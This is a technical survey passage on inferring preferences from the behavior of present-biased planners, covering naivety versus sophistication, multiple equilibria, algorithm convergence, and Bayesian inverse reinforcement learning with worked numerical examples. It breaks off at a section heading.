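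Under the β̂ definition, a learner has to estimate β and β̂ as well as the person's utilities and δ. Under Eliaz and Spiegler's definition, it has to estimate θ and what the person wants before and after the change. If the bias actually comes and goes, the learner also has to estimate how often it occurs. Sarver (2024), in *Behavioral Characterizations of Naivete*, covers both kinds of mistake by letting β vary at random. A person is naive if, for every level, they expect β to fall below it no more often than it actually does. This is the most flexible version, but it requires the learner to estimate two distributions of β, the actual one and the one the person expects.

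### A belief that lapses do not disprove

*Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis* (Asheim, 2008) applies the idea of misjudged odds to decisions over many periods. The person believes that today's preferences will persist into the next period with probability p, through the next two with probability p², and so on. In fact they never persist. Again, p = 0 is sophistication and p = 1 is full naivety.

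In Asheim's example, a task costs 1 now and brings a benefit of 5 one period later, with β = 1/2 and δ = 4/5. Doing it now is worth 1, doing it next period 1.2, and doing it in two periods 0.96, so the person would like to wait exactly one period. Asheim assumes that the person follows the same rule in every period until the task is done. A sophisticate then acts with probability 1/2 in each period, because expecting to act with that probability later makes acting now and waiting equally attractive.

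Someone with a positive p is sure that they will act next period if today's preferences persist. For their perceived probability of acting next period to total 1/2, they need to act with a probability of only (0.5 − p)/(1 − p) if their preferences change, and this is their actual probability of acting each period. The average delay is one period for a sophisticate, two periods at p = 0.25, and five at p = 0.4. If p is 0.5 or higher, the person never does the task.

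Behavior therefore changes smoothly with naivety, up to a point. If we used β̂ in the same example and still assumed an unchanging rule, even the slightest naivety would lead to endless delay.

Asheim's definition also explains why people might stay naive. Someone who is certain of a wrong β̂ should notice the mistake at the first lapse, but someone who believes in a probability can attribute a lapse to bad luck. That explanation becomes less plausible as lapses accumulate. A person with p = 0.4 would give ten changes of preference in a row a probability of less than 1 percent. Asheim concedes that people can keep the belief only if they have no doubt at all about p, a certainty he calls extreme but not irrational.

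A learner would have to estimate p and the person's preferences at each date. Asheim's definition does not require those preferences to have the β, δ form. But because the person acts at random, any finite delay is possible at every p below 0.5, so the learner would need to watch the person do many tasks to estimate p.

### Comparing what people expect to choose with what they choose

Ahn, Iijima, Le Yaouanq and Sarver (2019) define naivety without a model of how tastes change. As Sarver explains it, their definition uses data on which set of options, or menu, a person picks in advance and what they later choose from it. The test is whether the person, in advance, prefers the menu or a binding commitment to the option they will later choose. Sophisticates are indifferent because they know what they will choose. Naive people never prefer the commitment and sometimes strictly prefer the menu,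 because they expect to choose something better.

Sarver gives the example of smokers who sign a contract to quit, then smoke and lose the money they staked. The contract is a menu because someone who signs it can either quit or smoke and pay. The smokers would hardly have agreed in advance to smoke and pay, so they must have expected to quit.

This approach also shows what is wrong with some numerical scores of naivety. Two obvious scores are the difference β̂ − β and the share of the bias that the person foresees, (1 − β̂)/(1 − β). Sarver compares two people with δ = 1 who value money one for one. Ann (the names are added here) has β = 0 and β̂ = 0.9. Bob has β = 0.9 and β̂ = 0.98. Ann overestimates her β by 0.9 and foresees a tenth of her bias, while Bob overestimates his by 0.08 and foresees a fifth. By both scores, Ann is more naive.

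Ann and Bob each have one unit of money, and can either lock it up at 2 percent interest or keep it in an open account at 3 percent. Both would immediately spend any money in the open account. Ann foresees this, because 0.9 × 1.03 is less than 1, so she locks her money up and ends with 1.02. Bob expects to save, because 0.98 × 1.03 is more than 1, so he chooses the open account, spends the money, and ends with 1. Ann has made the better choice, although she is supposedly the more naive of the two.

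Bob does better at other interest rates. If the locked account paid 14 percent and the open account 15 percent, both would expect to save in the open account, but only Bob would.

Under the definition by Ahn and his co-authors, one person is more naive than another if the first turns down every beneficial commitment that the second turns down. If the two differ only in β and β̂, the first is more naive when the first has both a higher β̂ and a lower β, or when the second is sophisticated. Ann has a lower β̂ and a lower β than Bob, so neither is more naive. A learner should therefore estimate β and β̂ separately, because it can't tell from a single score which commitments a person would wrongly refuse.

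Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, compared expectations with choices in an experiment. Participants could win a prize on each of ten days if they remembered to log on to a website. Beforehand, he found the chance of winning at which each participant was indifferent between this task and a lottery for the same prize. A participant who was indifferent at 80 percent but logged on only half the time was naive. By this measure, 56 percent of participants were naive, 29 percent were sophisticated, and 15 percent were too pessimistic. The experiment tested forgetting rather than temptation, so these shares are weak evidence about present bias, but the method would work for either.

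The method can misclassify people who have other reasons to like or dislike a menu. People who want to stay flexible may look naive. People who expect to resist a temptation but find resisting unpleasant may pay to have it removed, which makes them look pessimistic. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) propose a different definition of naivety for people who can resist temptation but find it unpleasant. Le Yaouanq shows that this unpleasantness can explain choices that look pessimistic but not choices that look naive.

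A learner using the menu definition would not have to estimate β, but it would need both an advance choice and a later choice for every menu it judges. A measure of naivety about one menu does not predict what the person will do with another. To make that prediction, the learner needs a parameter such as β̂ and has to assume that it stays the same across situations. That assumption may fail even between choices about effort and choices about money. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) estimates the parameters separately for each, because assuming that they are equal can bias the results.

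Ordinary records of behavior also lack the most direct evidence of β̂, which is how likely people think they are to make each choice in future. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) assumes that people are sophisticated because β̂ is closely tied to these expectations and the data contain only the choices people make.

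## Multiple equilibria and computation in the sophisticated model

The procedure for predicting a present-biased person's behavior starts from the last period and works backward, but many decisions have no last period. People can put off changing a pension plan indefinitely. A sophisticated planner's choice today then depends on tomorrow's choice, which depends on the next day's, and so on without end. As a result, several patterns of behavior may be consistent with perfect foresight for the same person with the same utilities.

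Economists analyze the sophisticated model as a game between the person's successive selves. A strategy is an equilibrium if no self would gain by changing its action, given what the later selves will do. If there is a last period, working backward from it leaves only one equilibrium, unless some self is indifferent between two actions. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) adds random variation in utilities to this model. Exact ties then have probability zero, so the model predicts a single set of choice frequencies.

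### A task with no deadline

Asheim's task has a cost of 1, a later benefit of 5 and no deadline. It is worth 1 if the person does it now, 1.2 next period and 0.96 in two periods. A self therefore waits if the next self will act, and acts if the next self will wait.

Suppose the person does the task in odd-numbered periods and waits in even-numbered ones. In an odd period, waiting would delay the task by two periods, which is worth 0.96, less than acting now, so the person acts. In an even period, waiting would delay it by one period, which is worth 1.2, more than acting now, so the person waits. This is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse pattern. Acting in every period is not an equilibrium, because each self would rather leave the task to the next. Never acting is not one either, because any self would rather do the task than leave it undone.

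Asheim uses another equilibrium, in which the person acts with probability 1/2 in every period. The probability can stand for the person's uncertainty about what they will do later, so, as he points out, they need not literally toss a coin.

There are more equilibria. If the person will act with probability 1/2 in every later period, today's self is indifferent between acting and not acting and may act with any probability, so the model allows any behavior in the first period.

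A deadline removes the ambiguity, but arbitrarily. As in Sarver's example of a task with a growing cost, the person acts at once or waits one period depending on whether the number of periods is odd or even. Moving the deadline further away does not help, because first-period behavior keeps switching and never converges to an answer for the case without a deadline.

### What slight naivety does

The choice of equilibrium also determines how much harm a small mistake about oneself can do. Suppose a person's β is 0.5, but they expect it to be 0.6 in future (β̂ = 0.6) and assume that their later selves will act with the same probability in every period. Asheim calculates that they will expect this probability to be 7/8. Waiting then looks worth about 1.17 to them and acting is worth 1, so they wait. They reason the same way every period and never do the task. The same happens even if β̂ is 0.51,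 because they then expect their later selves to act with probability 0.53, and waiting looks worth 1.02.

If the person instead expects to alternate, they behave exactly like a sophisticate when β̂ is 0.6. A self with a present bias of 0.6 would value acting now at 1.4, acting next period at 1.44 and acting in two periods at 1.15, so the forecast selves alternate just as the real ones do. The person expects to act at every opportunity only when β̂ exceeds 5/8, and then they delay forever.

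A learner that sees someone put off this task forever would therefore conclude that β̂ is above 0.5 under one assumption and above 0.625 under the other. The learner might also be wrong to infer that the person misjudges β at all. Someone could know their present bias exactly and still never act, because each morning they switch to the equilibrium in which they act tomorrow.

### Ties, jumps and saving

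Ties can matter even when there is a deadline. Skalse and Abate give an example with hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on utility now, one period ahead and two periods ahead. A person can take a reward of 1/2 now or go on. If they go on, they will choose next period between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 one period later. Both options will then be worth 1, so they will be indifferent. But from the start the quick reward is worth 1/2 and the slow one 2/3, so their earlier self prefers the slow one. Going on is therefore strictly better than stopping if the later self will break the tie by waiting, and equally good otherwise. This cannot happen with exponential discounting, because a person who will be indifferent later is already indifferent now.

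A very small change in the rewards can also have a large effect. If the slow reward drops from slightly above 2 to slightly below it, the later self switches from waiting to taking the quick reward, and the value of going on falls from about 0.67 to 0.5. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020), in *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control*, explain that such jumps leave the sophisticated model ill-defined in many problems with more than two periods of choice. A self may want to get as close as possible to the point where a later self switches, without reaching it, and then has no best action.

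A sophisticated planner's saving can jump in response to a small change in wealth. If a later self would save when slightly richer but spend when slightly poorer, today's self has a reason to leave just enough money for the later self to save. Whether the later self would do so depends in turn on how the selves after it would behave. In *Consumption–Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* (2003), Krusell and Smith show that a sophisticated saver who faces no uncertainty can have a continuum of equilibrium saving rules, which lead to different levels of wealth in the long run.

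*Saving and Dissaving with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cao and Werning, 2018) gives conditions under which a person either saves at every wealth level or runs wealth down at every level. The direction is the same in all equilibria that depend only on current wealth, and it is determined by whether the interest rate is above a threshold set by the discounting parameters. Under those conditions, a learner can safely draw conclusions from the direction of someone's saving, but the amount may depend on the equilibrium.

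### Ways to narrow the predictions

One remedy is to add randomness. In Asheim's task, suppose the person makes softmax choices, foresees their own errors, and faces a distant deadline. With α = 5, the probability that they act is 99 percent in the last period, 28 percent in the one before, 47 percent in the one before that, and about 50 percent in every earlier period. More than a few periods before the deadline, its exact date no longer matters. With α = 50, the probability keeps alternating between about 95 percent and almost zero, however far away the deadline is. The alternation dies out only if choices are random enough, with α below about 14.

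The predictions also depend on whether the person foresees the noise in their later choices, so two learners could use the same α, β, δ and utilities and still make different predictions. In Skalse and Abate's softmax model of a sophisticated planner, the person plans as if their later choices will be free of error, and the noise enters only when they act. With α = 5, this model predicts that the probability of acting alternates between 55 and 27 percent, however far away the deadline is.

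Without a deadline, noise guarantees at least one equilibrium, but there may be several. Abbring and colleagues consider a rule that maps the choice probabilities a person expects in the future to their choice probabilities today. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that this rule leaves unchanged, and at least one exists because the rule is continuous.

For saving problems, Harris and Laibson (2001) restrict the cases they consider. As Ahn and colleagues describe it, they require enough risk aversion, enough uncertainty about future income, and a present bias that is not too strong. Ahn and colleagues themselves change the psychology, by letting people resist temptation at a cost. If u is the utility a person would like to maximize and v̂ is how tempting they expect each option to be, they value a set of options at

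max(u + v̂) − max(v̂),

where each maximum is over the options in the set. Both terms change smoothly as the options change, so the jumps disappear, and even a little self-control is enough. A learner that adopts this model has to estimate temptation and self-control as well.

Continuous time is another option. *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024) uses a model by Harris and Laibson (2013) in which the present ends at a random moment and everything after that is discounted by an extra factor β. Harris and Laibson show that when the present becomes vanishingly short, a consumer's problem has only one equilibrium.

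Shorter periods do not have this effect on every problem. If we halve the periods in Asheim's task and keep everything else the same, a delay of one, two or three half-periods is better than acting now, but a delay of four is worse. The person can then act in every fourth half-period, starting from any of the first four, so there are four alternating equilibria instead of two.

Economists also rule out equilibria by imposing further conditions, called refinements. The most common is that behavior may depend only on the current situation, not on the date or the past, which gives a Markov-perfect equilibrium. *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024) similarly looks for an investment rule that is best for today's investor if they will also use it in every later period. In Asheim's task, the situation stays the same until the task is done, so the Markov condition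 excludes the alternating patterns and leaves only the equilibrium with a probability of 1/2. Asheim prefers this equilibrium because he finds the alternating patterns unconvincing.

Asheim has also used the principle that one strategy beats another if no self is worse off under it and some self is better off. In the equilibrium that the Markov condition selects, the person acts with probability 1/2 and every self expects a value of 1. Under either alternating pattern, the selves who act get 1 and those who wait get 1.2, so both patterns beat that equilibrium. The principle does not rank the two patterns against each other, because each self prefers the one in which the next self acts.

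Skalse and Abate assume that a person who is indifferent between several actions picks each with equal probability. In their example, this makes going on worth 7/12, halfway between 1/2 and 2/3. They prove that this convention gives every action a unique value in any problem with a fixed maximum number of steps. The convention is convenient, but it is only an assumption about how people break ties.

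The rule does not cover problems without a fixed maximum length. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person can take a reward of 1 and almost certainly return to the same choice, or set off toward a reward of 100 that is 29 periods away. Setting off is worth 3.33. Taking the small reward at every visit is worth about 3.01, so a person who expects to keep taking it should set off now. But if they expect to set off at the next visit, taking one small reward first is worth about 4.1, so they should take it. Skalse and Abate conclude that every sophisticated policy here must be random. That is true if the person follows the same policy at every visit, but someone who counts visits can take the small reward a few dozen times and then set off, and no self would want to deviate.

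### Why the usual algorithms can fail

Standard programs for planning problems use one of two methods. Value iteration starts with a guess about how much each situation is worth, finds the best action given that guess, updates the guess, and repeats. Policy iteration starts with a complete plan, works out its value in each situation, switches to any action that looks better, and repeats. Under exponential discounting with δ below 1, each round of value iteration multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most δ, and each round of policy iteration produces a plan at least as good as the last in every situation.

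Present bias breaks both guarantees. Today's self gives later utility a weight of β relative to today's, but an earlier self does not apply β between those two dates. A change that makes today's self better off can therefore make earlier selves worse off, so no single measure of value improves with every such change.

In Asheim's task, policy iteration alternates between two plans, neither of which is an equilibrium. If the plan is never to act, acting looks better, so the new plan is to act in every period. But then waiting looks better, so the program returns to never acting. Value iteration is the same calculation as working backward from a deadline, so it alternates as well.

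Adding softmax noise can be enough to make value iteration converge but not policy iteration. With α = 5, both methods settle on the equilibrium in which the person acts with probability 1/2. With α = 10, the equilibrium is the same and value iteration still reaches it, but policy iteration, starting from a plan of never acting, ends up switching between probabilities of about 12 and 99 percent.

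*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) studies this problem in general. Entropy regularization gives the person a bonus for randomizing, which leads to softmax choices. The size of the bonus, λ, corresponds to 1/α. Cao and Wang prove that an equilibrium exists for any positive λ, and that some equilibrium of the original problem appears as a limit when λ shrinks to zero.

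Cao and Wang also prove that policy iteration converges to a unique equilibrium if discounting is strong enough, with an error that shrinks exponentially. A smaller λ makes the bonus distort the person's choices less but requires stronger discounting, so a program cannot simply reduce λ until the distortion is negligible. If policy iteration stops after a finite number of rounds, Cao and Wang can bound how much any self could gain by deviating from the resulting plan. The bound is the sum of the distortion from λ and the error from stopping early.

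The paper's example of failure is also a task that someone can postpone. Leaving the task undone costs 2 per period. The person chooses an effort a between 0 and 1, which costs a further 4a and finishes the task with probability a. The discount weights are almost exactly those of a quasi-hyperbolic planner with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, and λ is 0.01. If the program starts a round by estimating that an unfinished task will cost the person about 51 from the next period on, it predicts almost full effort. With full effort, the task would cost only about 3, which becomes the next estimate. This is less than the 4 it costs to finish the task, so the program predicts almost no effort and its estimate returns to about 51. It switches between these two estimates forever.

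These guarantees apply to a program that starts with a correct model of how actions affect the person's situation, not to one that must learn this by trial and error. Cao and Wang note that several reinforcement-learning algorithms for hyperbolic and other non-exponential discounting instead look for the plan that is best from the initial self's point of view. A learner that used one of these algorithms as its observation model would model the person as a resolute planner, even with the right discount function.

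### What this means for inference

To infer utilities, a learner usually needs a likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed behavior for each possible set of utilities. If the model has several equilibria, it does not supply one. In Asheim's task, the same sophisticated person with the same utilities could generate any of these:

| Equilibrium | Acts in period 1 | Acts in period 2 | Acts in period 3 |
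|---|---|---|---|
| Odd periods | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Even periods | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability 1/2 each period | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The learner has to add a selection rule, and its estimates will depend on that rule. Suppose it knows the cost of the task, β and δ, but not the benefit, v. If the person acts with the same probability in every period, that probability is 0.2v − 0.5 for any v between 2.5 and 7.5, so a learner that sees the person do 60 percent of such tasks at the first opportunity would infer a benefit of 5.5. If the person alternates, every v between about 4.7 and 7.5 leads to the same behavior, and the 60 percent reflects only how often a task arrived in an acting period. A longer record could separate these explanations, because 16 percent of the tasks would still be undone after two periods with a constant probability, and none would be with alternation.

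Combining data from different people can introduce an error. Suppose 100 people each have a benefit of 5, with half acting in odd periods and half in even ones. Fifty do the task in period 1 and fifty in period 2, so they complete the task on 100 of 150 opportunities. A learner that assumed a constant probability of acting would estimate it at two thirds and infer a benefit of 5.8.

Abbring and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes infer utilities without solving the game. Sophisticated people predict their own behavior correctly, so the learner can use the observed choice frequencies as the person's forecast. Given β and δ, and with the utility of one action set to zero, only one set of utilities fits the data. This works even if the model has many equilibria, as long as all the data come from one of them. If people follow different equilibria, the learner must first estimate each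 person's choice frequencies separately, which takes many observations per person. The method does not readily extend to naive or partially naive people, because their forecasts differ from their actual behavior.

The learner still needs a rule for selecting among equilibria to predict how people will respond to a change. If the benefit of Asheim's task rises from 5 to 6, someone who acts with a constant probability will act 70 percent of the time instead of 50, while someone who alternates will behave as before.

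## Inferring utilities and planner type together by Bayesian inference

If a person's planner type (naive or sophisticated) is unknown, a learner can estimate it along with their utilities. Evans and colleagues introduced this idea to machine learning. Their learner uses the route someone walks to a restaurant to infer what they like to eat, how strongly they discount the future, and whether they foresee their own temptations.

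### One formula, two forecasts

Let d be the number of steps between now and an action. A person in situation x values action a at

V(x, a, d) = u(x, a)/(1 + k·d) + the expected value of V(x′, a′, d + 1),

where x′ is the next situation, a′ is the next action, and k sets the strength of hyperbolic discounting. The person makes softmax choices based on these values.

To work out this value, the person has to forecast their next choice, a′. A naive planner forecasts it at a delay of d + 1, as if they will weigh the options then as they do now. A sophisticated planner forecasts it at a delay of 0, which is the delay both planners use when they act.

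For example, suppose a donut has a utility of 10 and a meal at a café has a utility of 28, with k = 1 and α = 1. The door of the donut shop is three steps away, and the café is two steps further on. At the start, the discounted values are 10/4 = 2.5 for the donut and 28/6 = 4.67 for the café, so a naive planner expects to buy the donut with a probability of only 10 percent. At the door, the values are 10 for the donut and 28/3 = 9.33 for the café, so the actual probability is 66 percent, which a sophisticated planner predicts from the start.

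The unknowns are the utilities u, the planner type (unbiased, naive or sophisticated), k, α, and the person's beliefs about which restaurants are open. By Bayes' rule,

P(u, type, k, α, beliefs | route) ∝ P(route | u, type, k, α, beliefs) × P(u, type, k, α, beliefs).

The last term is the prior, in which Evans and colleagues treat the unknowns as independent and give each a uniform distribution over a limited range. They then divide the ranges into a grid and calculate the probability of the observed route for every combination of values. The probability that someone prefers the café is the sum of the posterior over all combinations in which the café has the higher utility.

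### What a route reveals

The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical donut shops. One donut shop, D1, is slightly closer to the starting point. The other, D2, is on the shortest route to the café. Alice sets off along that route but goes into D2. Beth takes a longer route that avoids D2, and eats at the café.

Alice's route makes no sense for an unbiased person who knows the map. If she preferred donuts, she would have gone to D1, and if she preferred the café, she would have walked past D2. The learner therefore infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive.

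If Alice is naive, her route gives both a lower and an upper bound on the café's utility. This example uses the distances above, places D1 two steps from the start, and ignores noise. Alice set off for the café rather than D1, so the café's utility divided by 6 must exceed 10/3, which puts the utility above 20. She then gave in at D2, so the café's utility divided by 3 must be less than 10, which puts the utility below 30.

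Beth's detour suggests that she is a sophisticated planner. Suppose the detour takes her seven steps to reach the café. She preferred this to going to D1, so the café must be worth more than about 26.7. But if it were worth more than 30, she could have trusted herself to walk past D2 and taken the short route. These limits depend on k, so the learner has to estimate the utilities and the discounting together.

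(Evans and colleagues also give each restaurant a delayed utility, which arrives one step after the meal. This lets the model represent food that is tempting now and disappointing later.)

Without a safe detour, Beth would go straight to D1 unless she valued the café enough to resist D2. A sophisticate who prefers the café may therefore eat donuts more often. Evans and colleagues test this with three walks by the same person, who eats at a donut shop twice and takes Beth's detour to the café once. Their learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A learner that assumed no time inconsistency would infer a preference for donuts and treat the detour as noise.

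A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, but a learner that only counted meals, and started with every donut-eating frequency equally likely, would put a probability of 0.69 on a preference for donuts.

### Rival explanations and the role of the prior

Noise and planner type are competing explanations of the same behavior. Suppose Alice is unbiased and values the café at 28 and the donut at 10. With α = 1, she would turn in at D2 about once in 66 million times, but with α = 0.1 she would do so 14 percent of the time. How plausible the noise explanation is depends on how much prior probability the learner gives to values of α as low as 0.1. In the three-walk example, the probability of a preference for the café rises above 0.59 as the prior probability of high noise falls.

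Slides by Evans and colleagues show the same competition in an example of procrastination. Someone promises to comment on a friend's paper, which takes a day of tedious work with a utility of -1. Helping brings a benefit for every remaining day of an eight-day period, and each day the promise goes unfulfilled lowers utility very slightly. The person promises at once and then does nothing for seven days. An unbiased person would do the work if the benefit exceeded about 0.17 a day, and otherwise would not promise. A learner that assumes no bias infers a low benefit and a lot of noise. A learner that allows for naive discounting infers a benefit that is still low but somewhat higher, because strong discounting could explain some of the delay.

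False beliefs could also explain Alice's and Beth's choices. Alice may prefer donuts and not know that D1 is open. Beth may have wanted noodles, found the noodle shop closed, and settled for the café.

Suppose the café's and the donut's utilities are drawn at random from the same range. With k = 1 and the distances above, a naive person who knows the map would take Alice's route one time in twelve, because the café has to be worth between two and three times as much as the donut. An unbiased person who thinks D1 is closed would take it whenever they prefer donuts, which is half the time. The learner should favor naivety only if, before seeing her route, it considered a naive person who knows the map more than six times as likely as an unbiased person who is wrong about D1. Such a prior may be reasonable if Alice walks past D1 every day.

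Beth's route requires an even closer match. A sophisticated person who knows the map would take it only one time in 48.

A taste for variety is harder for the learner to consider. If Alice ate at the café yesterday, she may want something else today. Utility in this model depends on the current situation and action, so the learner can represent that preference only if the situation includes her recent meals. Observing more walks would help separate some of these explanations but not all, since Skalse and Abate prove that different utilities can produce identical behavior.

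### Comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether people draw similar conclusions from the same routes. In the first experiment, they told 120 judges that the walker knew the map, and showed them two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. One group then saw Alice's route and the other saw Beth's. The judges rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. Both were rated above love of variety and simpler preferences, such as liking donuts or enjoying a long walk.

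The judges in the first experiment had information that weakened the main alternatives to temptation. In the second experiment, the judges saw no earlier walks and did not know whether the walker's beliefs were accurate. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. False beliefs and ordinary preferences now ranked above temptation, both among the judges and in the model. Evans and colleagues attribute the model's result to the narrow range of utilities that temptation requires. The three leading categories of explanation were the same for the judges and the model, but there were only four categories, including "other."

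In the third experiment, 50 judges saw the three walks with two donut meals, and 54 percent inferred a preference for the café. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the usual 95 percent margin for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still suggests that many people consider more than the number of meals when they infer a preference.

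These experiments compare the learner's inferences with the opinions of human judges, not with anyone's true utilities. The judges and the learner could make the same mistake, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

### Does the planner expect to make mistakes?

Evans and colleagues assume that people foresee the noise in their later choices, whereas Skalse and Abate's planners expect to make no errors. This difference changes how likely each route is, and so what the learner infers from seeing someone take it.

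Suppose a sophisticated planner has β = 0.5, δ = 1 and α = 1, and values a donut at 10. They choose between the short route past D2 and an equally pleasant detour. If the café is worth 21, they will value it at 10.5 when they reach D2, slightly more than the donut. A planner who expects no noise in their choice at D2 expects to reach the café by either route, and takes the detour half the time. A planner who expects noise sees a 38 percent chance of choosing the donut, and takes the detour 89 percent of the time.

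| Café's utility | Probability of detour, no errors expected | Probability of detour, errors expected |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 99% | 94% |
| 21 | 50% | 89% |
| 25 | 50% | 64% |

A detour is strong evidence that the café is worth less than 20 if planners expect no errors, but it hardly distinguishes a value of 19 from one of 21 if they do expect errors.

If the noise instead comes from temporary circumstances, as in the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, a person who foresees it finds a future choice more attractive, because they can take advantage of those circumstances. Suppose an unbiased person with α = 1 will choose between options worth 10 and 11. The choice is worth 11 to them if they expect no noise, 10.73 if they expect to make errors, and 11.31 if they expect useful variation. If they expect useful variation, they would give up as much as 0.31 to keep the worse option. If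 they expect errors, they would give up as much as 0.27 to have it removed, and could look like a sophisticate despite having no present bias.

### From two types to a range of β̂

The model of Evans and colleagues has no partially naive planners. To include them, we could replace the hyperbolic weights with β and δ, use β̂ in the forecast and β in the actual choice, and put a prior on both β and β̂. For example, β could be uniform between 0 and 1, and β̂ uniform between β and 1, with some extra probability on β̂ = β (full sophistication) and β̂ = 1 (full naivety). To allow for people who are too pessimistic about their own self-control, we could also let β̂ fall below β.

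The restaurant map shows what this would add. Suppose β is 0.5, the donut is worth 10, there is no noise, and δ is just below 1, so that people prefer shorter routes when all else is equal. At the start, every meal is in the future, so present bias does not affect how the person ranks them, and they want to go to the café if it is worth more than 10. They expect to resist D2 if β̂ times the café's utility is more than 10, and they actually resist if β times its utility is more than 10.

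| Café's utility | Naive (β̂ = 1) | Partially naive (β̂ = 0.8) | Sophisticated (β̂ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | goes to D1 | goes to D1 | goes to D1 |
| 10 to 12.5 | gives in at D2 | takes the detour | takes the detour |
| 12.5 to 20 | gives in at D2 | gives in at D2 | takes the detour |
| Above 20 | walks past D2 | walks past D2 | walks past D2 |

The partially naive person takes the detour when the café is worth 12 and gives in when it is worth 15. A learner with only the naive and sophisticated types would have to treat one of these choices as noise or infer that the person's type had changed.

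A detour shows only that β̂ is below 10 divided by the café's utility, so the person may be partially naive rather than fully sophisticated. Giving in shows that β̂ is above that number. If the learner knew that the café was worth 15, seeing the person give in would narrow the range of β̂ from 0.5–1 to 0.67–1. If it did not know the café's utility, a more attractive café and a more naive person would explain the route equally well, and the prior would again determine how much of the choice to attribute to each.

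### Other limits on planning

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) extends joint inference to other limits on planning. It uses language models' choices in three games that set their own payoff against other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. From these choices, it estimates a joint posterior over the weight on each goal and five features of decision-making: noise, exponential discounting, how often a language model looks only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action, and random lapses. The tendency to avoid the previous action could represent a love of variety. But the method assumes that the planner expects to choose optimally in later rounds, so it cannot detect a mistaken forecast of future self-control.

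Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, estimate how far ahead people plan and let this vary from moment to moment. They studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their method correctly predicted 65 percent of actions in the first task and 72 percent in the second, compared with 55 and 63 percent for a standard method. Predicting people's own choices is a more demanding test than agreeing with human judges, but better prediction does not show that the inferred utilities are right. The method also estimates utilities before it estimates how planning depth varies, so it does not produce a joint posterior over the two.

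A short-sighted walker, who looks only a few steps ahead, may not think about D2 until they are almost there, whereas a naive walker thinks about it in advance and expects to walk past.

Even a single unknown limit can be hard to infer exactly. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers a simulated person's cognitive limit, on a scale from 0 to 1, together with their mistaken beliefs. The average error fell by 90 percent within 45 steps, but limits of 0.4 and 0.6 were hard to tell apart because they led to similar actions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovers biases in what simulated agents pay attention to in real traffic scenes, but assumes their utilities are known.

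## What goes wrong when the learner assumes the wrong type

Most learners fix one planning rule in advance rather than consider several planner types at once, which requires estimating a lot. In Skalse and Abate's toy gym, a learner that wrongly assumed the planner was naive ruled out the true value of exercise. We can work out the errors in both directions using the cinema example, where the films on successive Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13.

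### Two mistakes about the same four films

Suppose the learner knows that the first film is worth 3 and that β = 1/2 and δ = 1, but not what the other films are worth.

A sophisticate with one coupon uses it in week 1 on a film worth 3, and the learner assumes they are naive. Naifs think they could wait for any later film, so a naif would go in week 1 only if 3 were at least half the value of every later film. The learner therefore infers that the best film is worth at most 6, when it is worth 13. The sophisticate went in week 1 because they knew that if they waited, they would settle for the film worth 5 and never reach the one worth 13.

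Now suppose a naif writes the report in week 4, and the learner assumes they are sophisticated. A sophisticate would have foreseen in week 1 that waiting meant writing in week 4 and missing the last film, so they would have waited only if half that film's value was less than 3. The learner therefore infers that the last film is worth less than 6. But the naif waited in week 1 because they expected to write the report in week 2 and miss a film worth 5.

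Both learners would give bad advice. The first would predict that the person doesn't want to reserve a seat at the last film, although the sophisticate would give up as much as 3.5 units today for one. The second would think that writing in week 4 instead of week 1 left the person less than 3 units worse off, when the loss was 10 units.

If the learner knows the value of every film but not β, it gets β wrong instead. The true β is 0.5, but the first learner infers that it is at most about 0.23, as we saw with the coupon. The second learner infers that β is below 0.23, because a sophisticate would leave the report until week 4 only if 8, 5 and 3 were all greater than 13β.

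If neither learner knows β or the value of the last film, the first can conclude only that their product is at most 3, and the second that it is less than 3. The true product is 6.5. A learner with a strong prior that people are patient will infer that the film is poor, and one with a strong prior that the film is good will infer that the person is impatient. A learner with weaker priors will get both the film's value and the person's patience somewhat wrong.

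Assuming the wrong type is still better here than assuming no present bias. With β known, the learner infers the following about the last film, whose true value is 13:

| Observed behavior | Assuming no bias | Assuming the wrong type | Assuming the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticate uses the coupon in week 1 | at most 3 | at most 6 | at most 24 |
| Naif writes the report in week 4 | less than 3 | less than 6 | less than 24 |

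A learner who assumes the right type allows the week 4 film to be worth up to 24, because the limit can double each week. A sophisticate who goes in week 1 may have expected that, if they waited, they would settle for a film worth 6 in week 2. They would settle then because they would expect to choose a film worth 12 in week 3 over waiting for one worth 24 in week 4.

### Errors that show, and errors in the other direction

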